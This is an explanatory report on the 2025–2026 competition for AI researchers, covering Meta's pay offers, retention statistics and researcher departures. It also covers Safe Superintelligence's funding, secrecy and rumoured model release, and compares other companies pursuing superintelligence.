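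Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI and earlier led Google's AI research group Google Brain, made this case in 2025, when Meta's planned capital expenditure was about half as large. He wrote that an ordinary software start-up might spend 70% to 80% of its money on salaries, while a company that trains large models spends most of it on hardware. A decade earlier, he had built spreadsheets that estimated the output of different combinations of employees and chips, to find the best split of a fixed budget. Spending has since moved heavily towards chips, and the more hardware a company owns, the more it gains from people who use that hardware well.

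The break-even figure looks tiny, but it depends on several generous assumptions:

- It treats each dollar of spending as worth a dollar. If the data centres earn back only half of what they cost, the researcher has to make them 0.11% more productive.
- It counts all of Meta's capital expenditure, including the part that has nothing to do with the researcher's work. The data centres and chips also last for years, so one year's spending is a poor measure of the computing power in use that year.
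- It compares the researcher with nobody. Meta could have hired someone good for $5 million, so the other $70 million has to come from the difference between the two.
- It leaves out the effect on everyone else's pay. Colleagues who learn of a $75 million salary will want more themselves.

Nobody can measure a productivity gain of 0.055% in a research team either. Most of the expensive recruits may add little while one or two save a training run or find a better method, and an employer cannot know in advance which ones. The arithmetic shows that Meta could afford the packages, but it doesn't show whether Meta chose the right people.

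宁 thinks companies are paying for a kind of insurance. On a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, a badly configured training run can waste tens of millions of yuan within days, so someone who prevents one such failure may save enough to cover several years of their own pay. Employers also consider what they would lose if a rival hired the same person. 宁 calls the extra money a bottleneck premium, which goes to whoever has the scarcest skill at the time and disappears when another skill becomes scarcer. The premium also depends on how much cash the employer has. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on capital in 2026, and if their AI revenue disappoints, 宁 expects pay to fall as well.

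A recruit also brings knowledge of how another laboratory works. Chinese researchers call this knowledge the "recipe". It covers the size of the model, the mix of data and the many training choices that a team learns through expensive failures. A headhunter told 36氪, a Chinese technology news site, that about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining effort. One of them, according to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* ("AI's talent war goes mad"), the 36氪 article carried by 华尔街见闻, is Zhou Chang. He had led Alibaba's work on models that handle several kinds of data, and joined ByteDance in 2024 for more than 10 million yuan a year. The article credits his arrival with helping ByteDance to make rapid progress on such models and laying the basis for its successful video model, Seedance.

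The same article describes candidates who reveal their team's methods as early as the job interview, so this kind of hiring creates legal risks. Apple is suing OpenAI, which now employs more than 400 former Apple employees. Apple alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to get confidential information from job candidates, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

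Altman gave a more ambitious reason for the spending in August 2025. He told CNBC, in an interview reported by Fortune (2025), that companies were betting that these few people could find the ideas still missing on the way to superintelligence. He expected a handful of such ideas and a somewhat larger handful of people able to find them. A new idea could put a company ahead of everyone, whereas a recipe helps it catch up, and Meta's releases since 2025 suggest that it has mostly bought recipes.

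### Who refused, who joined and who left

Many people turned Meta down. Noam Brown of OpenAI and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google reportedly did so (Nolan, 2025, *Meta’s $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*). An investor told TechCrunch that one researcher chose Thinking Machines over an $18 million offer from Meta. Some OpenAI employees told Wired they doubted they would have as much influence at Meta as at OpenAI.

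But Meta's offers attracted enough people to staff a laboratory. Within two weeks of Altman's remark that none of his best people had accepted, Meta had hired seven OpenAI researchers, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped to create ChatGPT. Cheng Lu, an OpenAI engineer, called the departure of four of them a "huge loss" in a post he later deleted. Meta had soon hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from rival companies.

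OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, responded by telling staff that executives were "recalibrating" pay. The company later offered retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees' share options vest sooner, according to another DeepLearning.AI article, *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Before Meta's campaign, OpenAI had reportedly offered bonuses above $2 million and more than $20 million in equity to retain people who might leave for Safe Superintelligence. Google DeepMind reportedly held some researchers to contracts that barred them from joining a competitor for six to twelve months, and paid their full salaries during that time.

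Meta has since lost two of its three best-documented recruits. Pang left for OpenAI in February 2026 after about seven months, and OpenAI had spent several of those months trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. Most of his package depended on Meta's share price and how long he stayed, so he probably collected only a fraction of it. These conditions did not keep him at Meta, perhaps because a rival that wants someone badly enough can replace the pay they forfeit.

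Tulloch left in September 2026, less than a year after he arrived. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he waited until Meta had launched its Muse assistant. The Wall Street Journal reported that he was going to Anthropic, though neither company had confirmed this when TNW published *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. Meta did have his help while it rebuilt its models.

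### The founders of Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines suffered most from this kind of recruiting. Tulloch was the first co-founder to leave. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI. The start-up had recently been in talks to raise money at a valuation above $50 billion. Several of its investors told Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, that the news had completely surprised them. Meta took five more members of the founding team that spring, by TNW's count. Lilian Weng, another co-founder, announced her departure in late July, saying that the role was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI.

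According to Fortune (2026), the January departures showed a general weakness of young laboratories. These laboratories can promise founders shares that may one day be worth billions, but they cannot pay many employees close to a million dollars a year or more in cash, as Meta, Google and OpenAI can. Recruits may also see a start-up's options as the riskier form of pay.

Both men soon left OpenAI too. Zoph moved to Google and Metz to Meta in August 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) ("Star AI researcher once offered $1.5 billion leaves Meta"). It was Metz's third change of employer in about two years, as he had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024. He reports to Alexandr Wang at Meta, according to Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026).

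The technology commentator Parekh argues in *AI* that laboratories grow more alike when a few hundred people keep moving between them. Each company pays for an advantage over its rivals, but a recruit who brings one laboratory's methods to a second can later take both sets to a third. Axios adds that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay.

### What the retention figures measure

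News stories about the hiring campaign often quoted a retention rate of 64% for Meta, the lowest of the major AI companies. The figure comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. SignalFire published it on 20 May 2025, before Meta's campaign began, so it does not measure whether the expensive recruits stayed. It is the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. SignalFire also notes that Meta's AI staff have no separate LinkedIn profile, so the 64% covers the whole company, including people who sell advertising.

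The data company Zeki counted how many research and advanced engineering staff each laboratory gained for every one it lost. Fortune (2026) published the results in August 2026.

| Laboratory | Still employed after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
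| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) |

DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, so its position has worsened a lot. The second column partly reflects growth, though, since a company hiring quickly will have a high ratio even if many people leave.

A third set of figures, from a tracker called People in AI, looks worse for Meta. 宁 cites its finding that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. This differs from Zeki's three to one, perhaps because the trackers cover different periods or define researchers differently. The departures may also include people Meta laid off in October 2025. If the count is roughly right, Meta hired only about enough research scientists to replace those who left.

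People in AI also puts the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at 0.8 years. Rapid hiring alone could explain this short tenure, because the number of researchers there grew by about 150%. If a group of 100 grows to 250 within a year, at least 150 of its members, or 60%, arrived during that year, so the median is under a year even if nobody leaves.

### Missionaries, mercenaries and unvested shares

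People in the industry often describe this competition as one between missionaries, who work for a purpose, and mercenaries, who work for money. Altman made this argument in 2025 when he criticised Meta for recruiting with "a ton of upfront, guaranteed comp", according to TechRepublic's *Altman Slams Meta Over ‘Crazy’ $100M Poaching Offers to Top OpenAI Researchers*. That summer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not match Meta's offers. According to OODA Loop, he thought matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and said his employees were staying anyway.

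But staying can also be more profitable. A researcher might join a start-up with $8 million in shares that vest over four years. If the company is worth ten times as much a year later, the unvested three-quarters of the grant will have risen from $6 million to $60 million, and an outside offer of $50 million would leave the researcher worse off. OpenAI has used the prospect of such gains in its recruiting. An older report in The Information described offers of $5 million to $10 million a year, mostly in shares, to people who had to join before a share sale closed. Anyone who joined later would receive shares at a higher price, with less room to rise.

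SignalFire's figures fit both explanations. The employees counted in Anthropic's 80% retention rate joined between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was small and its shares were cheap, so they had equally good reason to stay whether they believed in its mission or wanted to get rich. DeepMind's retention rate was nearly as high without start-up shares to offer, which suggests that paper wealth doesn't fully explain why people stay. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. SignalFire credits Anthropic's culture and the autonomy it gives researchers, but also notes that part of its appeal is that it is new and fashionable.

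Shares in a private company are worth less to an employee than their quoted value suggests, because investors set that price in a funding round and employees get the money only if somebody later buys the shares. In an acquihire, ordinary employees' options can end up worthless, because the buyer may hire people without buying the company. Someone who chooses Meta's publicly traded shares over a start-up's options may simply be cautious.

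By August 2026 Anthropic was paying the highest salaries in the industry, according to TNW. Amodei had started to worry that new recruits were coming for the money and not the mission, a person familiar with the matter told Axios. Some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a possible stock-market listing. Others cared more about computing power, influence over what the company builds and the freedom to follow their own approach. It is hard to judge why someone refused an offer without knowing what they would have given up by leaving.

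Pay has also risen for researchers well below the top. In China, a researcher at a large company told 36氪 that ordinary algorithm researchers now expect at least 2 million yuan a year, roughly $280,000, up from 1 million the year before. Doctoral interns in the most sought-after fields can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day. These figures come from recruiters and employees and are hard to check, but they suggest that companies are competing for far more people than the few Meta wanted in 2025.

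Some researchers doubt they will be paid this much for much longer. They told Axios that they could lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. Weng's new job at OpenAI is to work on automating AI research in this way.

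## What is known about Safe Superintelligence, which has released nothing?

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company that Daniel Gross left for Meta, has the same declared goal as Meta. But while Meta has released a series of models since its reorganisation, SSI has not released a model, a product or a research paper. It has raised about $8 billion since June 2024 and employs about 50 people. Outsiders have to judge it on a few short company statements, one long interview with its chief executive, and remarks by its investors.

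### One goal and no product cycles

Investors took SSI seriously from the start because of Ilya Sutskever. He was one of the three creators of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current era of AI, and later worked on the GPT models as OpenAI's chief scientist. He and Jan Leike led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping advanced AI in line with human values. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*, recounts how Sutskever and other board members dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever expressed regret the following week, and he lost his board seat after Altman returned. He left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike resigned too and complained that safety had taken a "backseat to shiny products".

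Sutskever did not criticise OpenAI in public, but he, Gross and Daniel Levy designed their new company to avoid the problem Leike described. Their founding statement called it a "straight-shot" lab that would build a safe superintelligence without selling anything along the way. An ordinary AI company has to serve customers, add features and keep up with its rivals' releases, which takes researchers and computing power away from longer-term work. SSI would have no product cycles, and its business model would protect research and safety from short-term commercial pressure. OODA Loop reported that Sutskever told Bloomberg the company "will not do anything else" until it had built a safe superintelligence.

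The founders also promised to develop safety and capability together, treating both as technical problems that need scientific breakthroughs. They planned to make the company's systems more capable as quickly as they could, provided that safety "always remains ahead". They have never explained how they would measure which was ahead, or whether they would stop if safety fell behind, so nobody outside the company can check whether they are keeping the promise.

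SSI has no customers, and The Information pointed out when it launched that it would need substantial outside capital. Its freedom from commercial pressure has therefore always depended on patient investors.

### The money, round by round

SSI announced in September 2024 that it had raised its first $1 billion. SSI's *Updates* (2025) lists the investors as NFDG, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global and SV Angel. NFDG was Gross's venture firm, so some of the first round came from one of SSI's founders.

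In April 2025 SSI raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, more than six times the earlier one. Greenoaks, a venture capital firm, led the round with $500 million, and Google and Nvidia also invested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, invested again in July 2026. It called the investment "substantial" without giving a figure, but sources told Reuters and Bloomberg it was about $5 billion, according to it-daily's *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* (2026).

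| Round | Amount | Valuation | Basis for the amount | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | SSI's own announcement | $1 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Press reports, and a $3 billion total that Sutskever gave later | $3 billion |
| July 2026 | about $5 billion | not disclosed | Unnamed sources | about $8 billion |

Published totals vary widely. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) adds up the same three rounds to about $8 billion, and warns that company profiles on the web give anything from $3 billion to an invented $14.1 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives "more than $7 billion". Some sources may have counted the second round as $1 billion, because the press reported talks about "more than $1 billion"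 in February 2025, before SSI settled on $2 billion. The first $3 billion is well established, but the rest depends on unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters and Bloomberg.

The $32 billion valuation dates from April 2025, and nobody has published a newer one. The company has about 50 employees, so the valuation comes to more than $600 million per employee, roughly four times the figure for Recursive Superintelligence. At that valuation, $5 billion would have bought Nvidia around 15% of the company, but neither company has disclosed the size of the stake.

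### Meta's offer and Gross's departure

Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview released on 25 November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) asked Sutskever why a co-founder would leave a company that was making breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that SSI had been raising money at the $32 billion valuation when Meta offered to acquire it. He said that he refused, but that Gross "in some sense said yes" and gained access to a lot of money in the near term. Sutskever added that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta.

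Gross, the chief executive, left on 29 June 2025. Four days later Sutskever told staff and investors that he was taking over the job, that Levy was now president, and that the technical team would continue to report to him. He mentioned rumours of takeover interest but said SSI would carry on with its research. He wrote that it had the computing power and the people it needed, and that "we know what to do".

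Gross's exit is weak evidence about the research. He gave up a stake in a company that would be worth far more than $32 billion if it succeeded, which suggests he wasn't certain it would. But he also had reasons to leave that were unrelated to the research. The move gave him money sooner, and Nat Friedman, his partner in NFDG, was going to Meta too. A group of SSI's researchers leaving together would have been a much worse sign.

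In July 2025 Sutskever wrote that SSI knew what to do. In November he told Patel that he had some promising ideas and wanted to find out whether they were correct. "It's an attempt," he said. He reported "quite good progress" over the previous year but described no result. The November statement is probably closer to the truth, because he wrote the July one to reassure people who had just lost their chief executive.

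### From Google's chips to Nvidia's

SSI at first relied mainly on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, instead of the Nvidia processors that most labs use. The Decoder cites a report that Google was supplying them "in significant quantities". Google was both an investor in SSI and its main supplier of computing power, and it also competed with SSI through DeepMind.

The Nvidia deal gives SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of AI systems. According to NVIDIA (2026), the investment and the new hardware together will raise SSI's compute about tenfold. SSI expects to reach that level within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Neither company has said how much compute SSI had to begin with, so outsiders can't calculate the new total. FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will have 0.25 gigawatts in 2028, whereas the single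 data centre where Meta trained Muse Wonder is already on the scale of a gigawatt.

Sutskever argues that comparing companies by total compute is misleading. His rivals raise far more money, but he told Patel that they spend much of it on answering customers' questions, sales staff and engineers who build product features. They split what remains for research among many projects, while SSI can put nearly everything into one line of research.

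He also argued that new ideas seldom need the largest computers. AlexNet used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that researchers adopted the transformer widely only after others had shown that it kept improving at larger scales, so a lab with 50 ideas might need a lot of compute to find out which one will also keep improving. Patel also cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised by then. At that rate, SSI's new total of $8 billion would last about a year and a half.

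Sutskever said in 2025 that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and anyone else that its approach was correct. When the Nvidia deal was announced eight months later, he said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up". The two statements are compatible if SSI's small experiments worked and it now needs to repeat them at a larger scale, or if those experiments were inconclusive and only a larger run could show whether the approach works.

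### What Sutskever says he is building

Sutskever has described SSI's goal in some detail but has said hardly anything about its method. He thinks that today's models generalise far worse than people and that SSI has ideas for fixing this. When Patel asked what they were, he said he had many opinions on the question but lived in a world where "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

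The system he has in mind would be an exceptionally good learner. He compared it to a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but can go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. SSI would release it before it had mastered these jobs, and it would learn them through practice. This differs from the usual definition of superintelligence, because when first released, the system might do worse than an experienced professional at almost everything.

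Sutskever would also want the AI to be "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He suspects that this would be easier than making an AI care about humans alone, since the AI would be sentient too. Patel objected that AIs would eventually make up most sentient beings, so a system with this goal might not put people first. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion. He said it would help if the power of the strongest systems "was somehow capped", but he did not know how to do that.

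SSI's founding statement begins with the claim that superintelligence "is within reach". In the interview, Sutskever said people do not yet know how to build the systems he was discussing, and he estimated that systems that learn like humans are 5 to 20 years away.

### The rumour of August 2026

Gavin Baker, the founder of the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI planned to release its first model in August 2026. Chen (2026) discussed the claim in *Nvidia's $5 Billion Bet on Ilya Sutskever* on 7 August. Atreides has reportedly invested in SSI, so Baker was in a position to know the company's plans, but he also stood to gain if other people became excited about them. His remark was still the best evidence available, because he made a specific claim with a deadline under his own name.

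The next clues were much vaguer. Around 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just received access to a new model, which he did not name, and that it would be the most important release of the year. The same day the AI commentator Andrew Curran passed on a rumour, which he said he had not verified, that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) ("Is Ilya's new model coming?") linked both posts to SSI, on the grounds that Casado's firm was an investor and might see the model early. That is possible, but Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI companies.

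On 26 August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI intended to launch its rumoured model by early the following week, and that some experts believed people close to Sutskever were already testing it. According to these unnamed experts, the model could update its weights while reading. An ordinary model's weights stay fixed after training, and it holds a new document only in temporary memory. The experts also thought SSI had solved the problems that spoiled earlier attempts, in which models lost information or safety training as they learned.

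Globes supported this with a post by an unnamed researcher at the University of Toronto, who had tried a model from a secretive company and marvelled that it had "unlimited contact" and knew everything he had written in 15 years. "Contact" is presumably a mistranslation of "context", the text a model can hold in temporary memory. If so, the post describes a very large version of the memory existing models already have, and gives no reason to think the weights were changing. The researcher did not name SSI either.

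By the end of August, Baker was the only named person who had said that SSI was about to release something, although the story seemed to have several sources. Readers would connect the other posts to SSI only if they already believed him. SSI did not comment.

SSI launched nothing in August. FutureSearch (2026) checked the company's updates page in mid-November and found nothing newer than the Nvidia announcement. No model had appeared by 25 November, and news coverage up to 6 December does not mention one. Baker was wrong about the date, though SSI may have postponed a release or shown a model privately. No public evidence supports the claim about weights that update during reading.

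### Forecasts of a first release

In August, the forecasting company FutureSearch gave a 38% chance that SSI would release or announce something before the end of 2026. It lowered this to 5% by 14 November and to 3% in its latest forecast, which also covers the period to the end of 2028.

| First thing SSI shows the public by the end of 2028 | Probability |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 40% |
| Research publication or demonstration | 30% |
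| Hosted model or access for developers | 24% |
| Product for businesses | 4% |
| Product for consumers | 2% |

The forecaster lists the known events in the company's history, starts from its record of silence, and then adjusts for evidence such as the Nvidia deal. The short-term forecast is based mostly on the silence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, divides the number of events plus one by the number of periods observed plus two. SSI had been silent for 29 months, so the rule gives a 1 in 31 chance, or about 3%, that the silence would end in the next month. For the seven weeks left on 14 November, it gives about 5%, the same as FutureSearch's estimate.

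The longer-term figures depend much more on judgement, and partly on a mistake about dates. FutureSearch dates Sutskever's interview with Patel to July 2026 and counts his more relaxed attitude to early releases as a fresh sign that a release might be coming. The podcast's listing dates the episode to 25 November 2025, and *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeared the same day. In the interview, Sutskever also gave SSI's total funding as $3 billion, which would have been wrong after the Nvidia deal. He had therefore softened his position a year before the forecast, and SSI had released nothing in the meantime.

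FutureSearch also expects SSI to have a frontier-class model around June 2030, though the public may learn of it only through leaks and expert assessments. FutureSearch's median forecast for SSI's valuation at the end of 2027 is $35 billion, with a range from $30 billion to $100 billion. The median is close to the last disclosed valuation largely because SSI may never disclose a new one.

### What the investors' confidence is worth

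Nvidia's backing is better evidence about SSI's research than any other investor's. Nvidia said in its announcement that it entered the partnership after "obtaining rare access" to that research. It employs many AI researchers and works closely with every large lab, so it should be able to judge whether SSI's experiments are promising. Outsiders can reasonably infer that SSI has some results and that they held up when competent people examined them.

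But the examiners also had a commercial interest in the deal. SSI will presumably spend much of the new money on Nvidia's systems, and Globes expects Nvidia to recover its investment this way. The deal could make sense for Nvidia even if it thought SSI would probably fail, especially since it moves a prominent customer away from Google's chips. Nvidia has another reason to invest because the two companies will work together on its future hardware.

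SiliconANGLE made the evidence sound stronger than it was when it wrote that Nvidia had credited SSI with "a number of significant research milestones". Nvidia mentioned no milestones in its announcement. It said that SSI had been "quietly advancing a new research direction", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, looked forward to breakthroughs that SSI had yet to make.

The earlier investors knew even less. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that they had only limited insight into the research, so the $32 billion valuation mostly reflected Sutskever's reputation. No investor has said what SSI's method is, how it compares with a current frontier model, or whether it makes AI safer.

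### The case for and against secrecy

Secrecy protects SSI's ideas, which are its main asset. Sutskever says there are now "more companies than ideas", and a company with a good idea and relatively little compute would quickly lose its advantage if a larger rival learned of it. He thinks even showing a finished system would help competitors, who might not see how it worked but would know that something different was possible and start looking for it. A lab that stays quiet also does not have to rush out a release when a rival makes one.

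Safety is another argument against publishing. If SSI found a much more powerful way to train AI and published it, every other lab could use it, including those that cared less about safety.

Patel argued the opposite in the interview. Aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became much safer because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He could think of no other field in which engineers had made a product safe mostly by thinking about it in advance. People would also have more time to adapt to superintelligence if they met weaker versions first. SSI's secrecy also means that outside researchers cannot test any safety method it may have.

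Sutskever accepted much of this. He said he now placed more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance", because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. He expected that seeing it would make companies more cautious and governments more willing to act. Asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he said "Maybe", and added that it might change course if the work took too long or if the public would benefit from seeing powerful AI sooner.

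Sutskever also said that SSI would release its system gradually even if it did go straight to superintelligence, so the only question was what to release first. The choice matters because a lab that begins with a weak model can learn from its mistakes while they do little harm, whereas one that waits until it has a superintelligent learner will make its first public mistakes with a much more powerful system. Investors may make that choice before Sutskever does, as Globes reports that some are thought to be pressing him to show progress towards a product.

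## Which other companies are trying to build superintelligence?

The table lists ten competitors to Meta and Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI, Microsoft, Alibaba, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence use the word "superintelligence" for what they are building. The other five describe their goals in different terms, though some of those goals are just as ambitious.

| Company | Goal in its own words | Main method | Recent model | Money raised or spent | As of |
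|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "a superintelligence research company" | Large language models with reinforcement learning | GPT-6.2 Astra | More than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Large language models with reinforcement learning | Gemini 4 Neon | Google pays | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Large language models with reinforcement learning | Claude Fable 5.2 | About $81 billion of shares sold at its stock-market listing | November 2026 |
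| xAI | "understand the universe" | Large language models with reinforcement learning | Grok 4.5 | SpaceX pays | July 2026 |
| Microsoft | "Humanist Superintelligence" | Specialised systems with limited autonomy | MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system | Microsoft pays | November 2025 |
| Alibaba | "artificial superintelligence (ASI) that surpasses humans" | Large language models, many with open weights | Qwen4 Max | $52 billion planned over three years | Plan September 2025, model November 2026 |
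| Thinking Machines | "AI that extends human will and judgment" | Language models that customers can retrain | Inkling 2 Small | $2 billion, with talks on about $5 billion more | November 2026 |
| AMI Labs | systems that "predict how situations evolve" | World models | None | $1.03 billion | September 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | "make first contact with superintelligence" | Reinforcement learning without pretraining | None | $1.1 billion | September 2026 |
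| Recursive Superintelligence | "recursive self-improving superintelligence" | Automated AI research | None, but some test results | More than $650 million | July 2026 |

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI uses the word "superintelligence" most directly. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the company was a superintelligence research company "before anything else". But when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its executives talked about AGI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the release the beginning of the AGI era. When journalists asked him whether the model could herald AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model." This was much more cautious than his statement about the AGI era, and he did not say which definition of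 AGI he meant.

OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra with more than 100,000 graphics processors at its site in Texas, and for the first time it used other models to supervise the training. It released the model first to a limited number of organisations. Altman said that OpenAI was already slowing parts of its development because its models' abilities were outpacing the safeguards. Even so, the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

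Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, mostly avoids the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and running as millions of copies, which he summed up as a country of geniuses in a data centre. Such a system would come close to meeting the strict definition of superintelligence, so Anthropic's ambition is similar to OpenAI's, though its vocabulary differs. Anthropic also has the money to pursue it, having sold about $81 billion of shares when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

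Google DeepMind mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence in its mission statement, but its researchers write about both. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, lists four routes from AGI to superintelligence:

- scaling up models and data;
- a shift to a different kind of technology;
- better coordination among many AI agents;
- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems.

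He thinks questions about what comes after AGI are moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research and governance. The established companies rely mainly on the first route but also work on the last two. Most of the start-ups below are betting on a different technology or on recursive self-improvement.

These three companies had the strongest public models in late 2026, and the differences between them were small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter on AI, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 62 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were level on another index, the ECI. The companies' ranking therefore depends on which tests someone chooses and which company released a model most recently.

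Google's result is better than its reputation suggests. So many researchers have left DeepMind for rivals that people in the industry have begun to think it is struggling, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026). Losing well-known researchers could still hurt DeepMind later, since today's models reflect research done a year or more ago.

### xAI and Microsoft

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. It says it wants to understand the universe, a goal that would probably require superintelligence but does not mention it. Its Grok models use the same general method as those of the three leaders.

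Grok did well but did not lead in a July 2026 comparison on Design Arena, which ranks models by the web applications they build. People compare two applications without knowing which model made which. In the results that Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reproduces, Grok 4.5 scored 1271, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1260, while Anthropic's three best models scored between 1285 and 1333. Building web applications is only one skill, and people may prefer an application because it looks good.

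Microsoft came late to the competition because of its contract with OpenAI. The contract kept Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train, measured in computing power. Mustafa Suleyman told Fortune that the cap was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. After the restriction ended, he announced the MAI Superintelligence Team and said a new cluster of Nvidia chips was already running.

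Suleyman names three areas in which he wants to apply humanist superintelligence:

- **Medicine.** He expects systems with expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis within a few years.
- **Clean energy.** He predicts cheap and abundant renewable power and storage before 2040, with AI helping to design materials and run the grid.
- **An AI companion for everyone.** It would help people learn, organise their lives and think through problems, and would sometimes push back against what they want.

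The companion fits badly with his preference for specialised systems, because a helper that teaches any subject and takes on any chore has to be general. It also sounds much like what Meta calls personal superintelligence.

Medicine fits better, but Microsoft's main example depended on another company's model. MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, software that directs other models through a diagnosis by having them ask questions, order tests and check each other's reasoning. Microsoft's researchers got their best published result in 2025 by pairing it with OpenAI's o3. They showed that careful organisation can get much more out of an existing model, but this was not evidence that Microsoft could train a frontier model of its own, which is the new team's job.

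### Alibaba and the Chinese open-weight models

Alibaba, the Chinese online retail and cloud computing company, named superintelligence as its goal in September 2025. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual technology conference in Hangzhou that AGI now appeared certain and that AI would then surpass humans. According to ChinaTalk (2025), no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence before. Chinese executives had usually been more cautious and presented AI as a practical tool.

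Wu described three stages in which models first acquire general intelligence, then learn to act on their own, and finally improve themselves, according to TechNode (2025). He said AGI would free people from 80% of routine work, while superintelligence would produce "super scientists" and "super engineers", according to an English summary of the speech in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*.

Alibaba had a commercial reason to describe the future this way. Wu predicted that only five or six cloud platforms would dominate the world market, and he wanted customers and investors to believe that Alibaba's would be one of them. He said that Alibaba was spending 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years and would add to that. The original plan comes to roughly $17 billion a year, about an eighth of Meta's expected capital spending for 2026. Wu also expected Alibaba's data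 centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

Wu also wanted to keep Alibaba's Qwen models open and make them "the Android of the AI era", a reference to Google's free operating system for phones. Alibaba rents out computing power, so it can profit from a free model if people run it on Alibaba's machines. Mowshowitz lists a new model, Qwen4 Max, among the releases of November 2026.

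The best Chinese open-weight models seem to be a few months behind the American leaders. On Design Arena in July, GLM 5.2, from Z.ai, had a rating of 1275, above Claude Opus 4.6 (1257) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (1187), which were among the top models in April. The leader in July, Claude Sonnet 5, had a rating of 1333. If these ratings work like chess ratings, people would prefer Sonnet's application to GLM's about 58% of the time, so many users would hardly notice the difference.

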